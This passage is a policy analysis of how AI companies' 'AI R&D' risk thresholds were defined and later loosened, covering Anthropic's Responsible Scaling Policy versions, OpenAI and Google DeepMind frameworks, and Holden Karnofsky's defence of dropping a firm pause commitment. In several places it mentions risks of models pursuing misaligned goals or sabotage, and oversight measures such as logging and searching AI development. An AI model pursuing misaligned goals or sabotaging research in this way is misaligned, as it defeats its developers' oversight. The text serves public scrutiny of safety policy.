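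The system card's finding concerns the acceleration test, which requires a speed-up that is at least twofold, sustained and caused by AI. Progress that was 1.7 times as fast because of AI would not meet the test, and neither would a twofold speed-up that soon faded. The finding is therefore consistent with AI speeding up Anthropic's research considerably.

So much extra code could still produce a much smaller acceleration. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so her work overall goes less than 1.8 times as fast. Her team may also have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Some of the additional code goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have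 taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but that estimate doesn't mean Anthropic developed its models four years sooner.

Taken at face value, the figures show that Claude had not met the substitution test by September 2026. They also show no dramatic acceleration, if "dramatic" means a lasting doubling. A company that set the bar at 1.5 times could not use the system card's finding to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

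Anthropic made all these measurements itself, and it has reasons both to advertise what Claude can do and to avoid a finding that would call for costly safeguards. IFP argues that a proper evaluation of automated AI research needs more than private studies by AI companies. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing power from public sources, but they cannot see who directed a piece of research or how often a person had to step in. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential channels for companies to report some of this data, including how they use AI in high-stakes decisions. The data might be published only as industry-wide totals.

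## How company policies adopted and then loosened the trigger

By the time Karnofsky published his AI R&D tripwire in December 2024, three leading developers already had one. OpenAI included automated AI research in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind included it in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Anthropic added it to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October. The table compares these versions with later ones. The OpenAI rows give its highest risk level, Critical.

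| Policy | Before Karnofsky's December paper? | What AI must be able to do | Test | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Conduct AI research fully autonomously | Substitution | No further development until safeguards reduce the risk |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Yes | Greatly speed up AI research, or automate all of it at a fraction of the labour cost | Both, as separate levels | Safeguards not yet matched to each level |
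| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | Do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or double the pace of progress | Either | Stronger security, and a case that the risk from misaligned goals is under control |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No | Substantially speed up AI progress, or do all the work of any AI research team at Google at comparable cost | Both, as separate levels | Stronger security, strictest for full automation |
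| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | Fully automate AI R&D, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace | Either | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Acceleration | Company goals and risk reports, with the strictest safeguards only recommended |

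Of the three earlier policies, Anthropic's is the closest to Karnofsky's sketch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic estimated that bigger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after training had multiplied effective compute about 35 times a year since 2018. Two years of such progress in one year would multiply it roughly 1,000 times (35 × 35). Karnofsky's substitution test is much harder to meet, since it requires AI to do the work of whole research teams. But Anthropic had paired the same two kinds of test eight weeks before his paper came out. It had also given one of his reasons, that skill at AI R&D could be an early warning of research ability in other fields.

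### Whether the idea spread from Carnegie

The dates show that companies did not take the AI R&D trigger from Karnofsky's paper, but he did help METR create the general form of the policies in 2023. Anthropic's 2024 policy credits METR's framework, and Transformer lists the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government among the other pioneers.

Karnofsky also learned from the companies. When his September 2024 paper appeared, he could already draw on frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By his own account, he began spending a lot of time advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, which would be around the same time. Ideas could have passed between him and Anthropic's staff in either direction before the October policy and the December paper were published.

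Similar wording alone doesn't show that a later policy copied the December paper. Google DeepMind's February 2025 threshold seems the most likely to have done so, because it came two months later and also refers to research teams and comparable costs, but Google DeepMind had already combined full automation with a cost comparison in May 2024. Most companies probably followed Anthropic instead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic and note that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

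### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do the entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5 if it caused the dramatic acceleration. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them.

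On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with one that did not include AI R&D-4.

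The new policy, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. At the AI R&D threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, including people backed by a powerful state and anyone inside the company, even the chief executive. It recommends an equally strong argument that the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

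Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold is to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and search them with AI, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and improve its search for jailbreaks. These projects are useful, but Anthropic could finish all of them and still be unable to make the arguments it recommends, and the policy would not then require it to stop.

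Anthropic sets out the detailed goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades its own progress towards them and describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and gives its reasons for continuing. The reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant additional risks. This matters for AI R&D because the danger can begin before any release.

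Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not fulfil. They also valued the new reports, though their main reservation about them is that Anthropic still sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

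### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that three problems had together made the old policy unworkable, one of which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

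Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. It did so in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards against weapons misuse and theft, and it found them manageable. This rule is workable when a company is uncertain about the danger but can supply the safeguards. If the company can't supply them, the rule requires it to pause, on evidence too weak to persuade its rivals or a government to act as well.

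Anthropic expected to face this problem at the higher thresholds. As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the strictest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. But even at the AI R&D threshold, version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the level below. SL4 is still very demanding, since it is meant to stop states from stealing model weights, but RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is impossible.

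The remaining problem was slow government action. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but by Karnofsky's account, no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic cannot solve the problem alone, but argue that by its own logic, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

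### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay development and deployment, in an appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that reach the AI R&D threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

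Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the escape clause was meant for. The larger change is to the default when Anthropic doesn't know where its rivals stand. Under the 2024 policy, the strict rule applied until Anthropic concluded that a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards. Now the strict rule applies only once Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, and the company concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information. It can still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

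### What became of the AI R&D threshold

Version 3.0 kept only an acceleration test, which was roughly the old AI R&D-5. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

In July Anthropic brought back a substitution test. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five). This is much closer to Karnofsky's December 2024 wording than the earlier entry-level researcher threshold was. If his paper shaped any company's threshold, it was probably this one, through his work at Anthropic, where he had led the development of version 3.0.

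Anthropic made the acceleration test harder to meet. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the best pace it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic had previously used an average pace as its baseline, so switching to the best pace by itself makes the test harder.

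Anthropic also settled a difficult case, in which a shortage of chips would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools double it again. The model has not crossed the threshold because the overall pace stays the same, even though half of the progress depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that the two effects could keep cancelling each other out. But if the shortage ended, progress would suddenly double, and the company would have had no formal trigger to prepare for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

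### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky published a long essay defending version 3.0 on the day it took effect. He accepted significant responsibility for the change, which he had started pushing for in February 2025, a month after he joined the company full-time. He considered the new policy an improvement and did not present it as a regrettable concession to politics.

Karnofsky says the 2023 policies had three goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary industry-wide pause was never a core goal. He thinks a commitment could serve the three goals without being ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly set for itself.

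Karnofsky's best evidence that this worked is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks that would yield weapons advice. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests largely because of the policy, which also helped win cooperation from the many teams whose work the classifiers affected. He is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to build its security capacity, but also to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that more routine improvements suffered as a result.

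AI R&D-5, by contrast, did little to motivate anyone because its requirements were so far out of reach. Staff generally took it to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the threshold within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or restrictions that would slow the company just as much. The threshold also gave people a strong reason to decide that a model had not crossed it, because declaring that it had could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt this pressure.

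This is his best argument, and it applies especially well to AI R&D, where Anthropic's assessments had become so subjective. But Anthropic could also have dealt with the pressure by letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, so that the people making the judgement had less to lose. Karnofsky answers that external review is still experimental and that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find. Ideally, he would have required external review somewhat earlier than version 3.0 does.

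He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would do much good. Some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and many people would see it as a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't believe anyone can describe them well enough in advance to commit to a pause.

### Whether Karnofsky reversed his position

Critics who replied to the essay thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that people had relied on the commitment to pause, even in career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. Williams and Freund partly blamed Anthropic for giving the impression that the commitment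 was binding and failing to correct it.

The critic who had spoken to the employees thought Karnofsky's statements had been consistent. Others disagreed, citing his September 2024 definition, which included a promise to delay. Karnofsky replied that in his writing on if-then commitments he had always relied on government policy to reduce risk and had generally discussed escape clauses.

The 2024 paper supports him on both points, since it called for regulation in the long run and proposed the escape clause. Nobody who read all of it should have concluded that he wanted one company to stop while the others kept racing.

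The critics are right that the commitment has changed. Delay was the default in the 2024 paper, with a particular exception, whereas version 3.0 requires a delay only under particular conditions. Anthropic also didn't use the exception. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". In December 2024 Karnofsky introduced his six tripwires as capabilities that could deserve "pre-commitments", but by 2026 he was arguing against committing in advance to a pause. He acknowledges some of this, writing that binding commitments have turned out to be harder to get right than he had thought.

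Karnofsky admits that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought companies could not protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He still thought it was worth agreeing on the goal and working towards it, in the hope that someone would find a solution. That may have been a sensible way to start, but it means he doubted from the beginning whether a company could provide one of the main safeguards for AI R&D in the scenario where it would be needed most urgently.

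Karnofsky also predicted in the essay that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because a model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. This followed the logic of an if-then commitment, since OpenAI had named the capability in advance and acted before it was certain that the model had it. Its other pauses were responses to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The August pause is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, though it covered only part of OpenAI's work and the trigger was cyber capability, not AI R&D.
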